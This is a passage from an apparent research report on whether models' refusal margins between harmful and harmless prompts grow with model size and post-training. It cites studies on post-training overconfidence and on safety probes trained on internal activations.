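| 7 billion | 0.71 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

Among the base models, the mean margin doubled while the spread shrank. Larger logits would have widened the spread, so this growth looks real. Post-training raised the mean margin of the 7-billion-parameter model by 75%, but raised its ratio to the spread by only 24%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the increases were 62% and 8%. Much of the apparent gain from post-training was therefore a change of scale, as in the earlier test of human and AI texts.

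The ratios are only approximate because a few extreme margins can inflate the spread. If the margins were normally distributed, a ratio of 0.28 would imply 61% agreement, but the model's actual agreement was 73%. Agreement is less sensitive to extremes, and it also rose with size and post-training.

Two other studies suggest that post-training sharpens probabilities for reasons unrelated to a reply's quality. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined confident answers layer by layer. In the post-trained models, the gap between the two most likely tokens widened steeply in the last few layers, whether the answer was right or wrong.

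*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared models of different sizes in three families. Size hardly affected the base models' uncertainty relative to human writers, but the extra certainty from post-training shrank as models grew. If the same is true of refusals, a larger assistant could have smaller raw margins without being any less safe.

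The standardised gap between harmful and harmless prompts would be a better measure of growth than raw margins, but no study found in the search reports it by model size. The closest evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), which trained simple classifiers, called probes, to make safety judgments from the internal activations of 20 base models. On six new datasets, the lowest error a probe could reach fell as a power of model size. Larger models evidently contain more usable information about safety, but a probe can read information that has no effect on what the model writes.

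Even if a larger model did use that information, its margin on harmful prompts might not grow. It could have the same margins as a smaller model on harmful prompts and differ only on harmless ones, as with the invented models X and Y. A tester who recorded margins only on harmful prompts would see no improvement.
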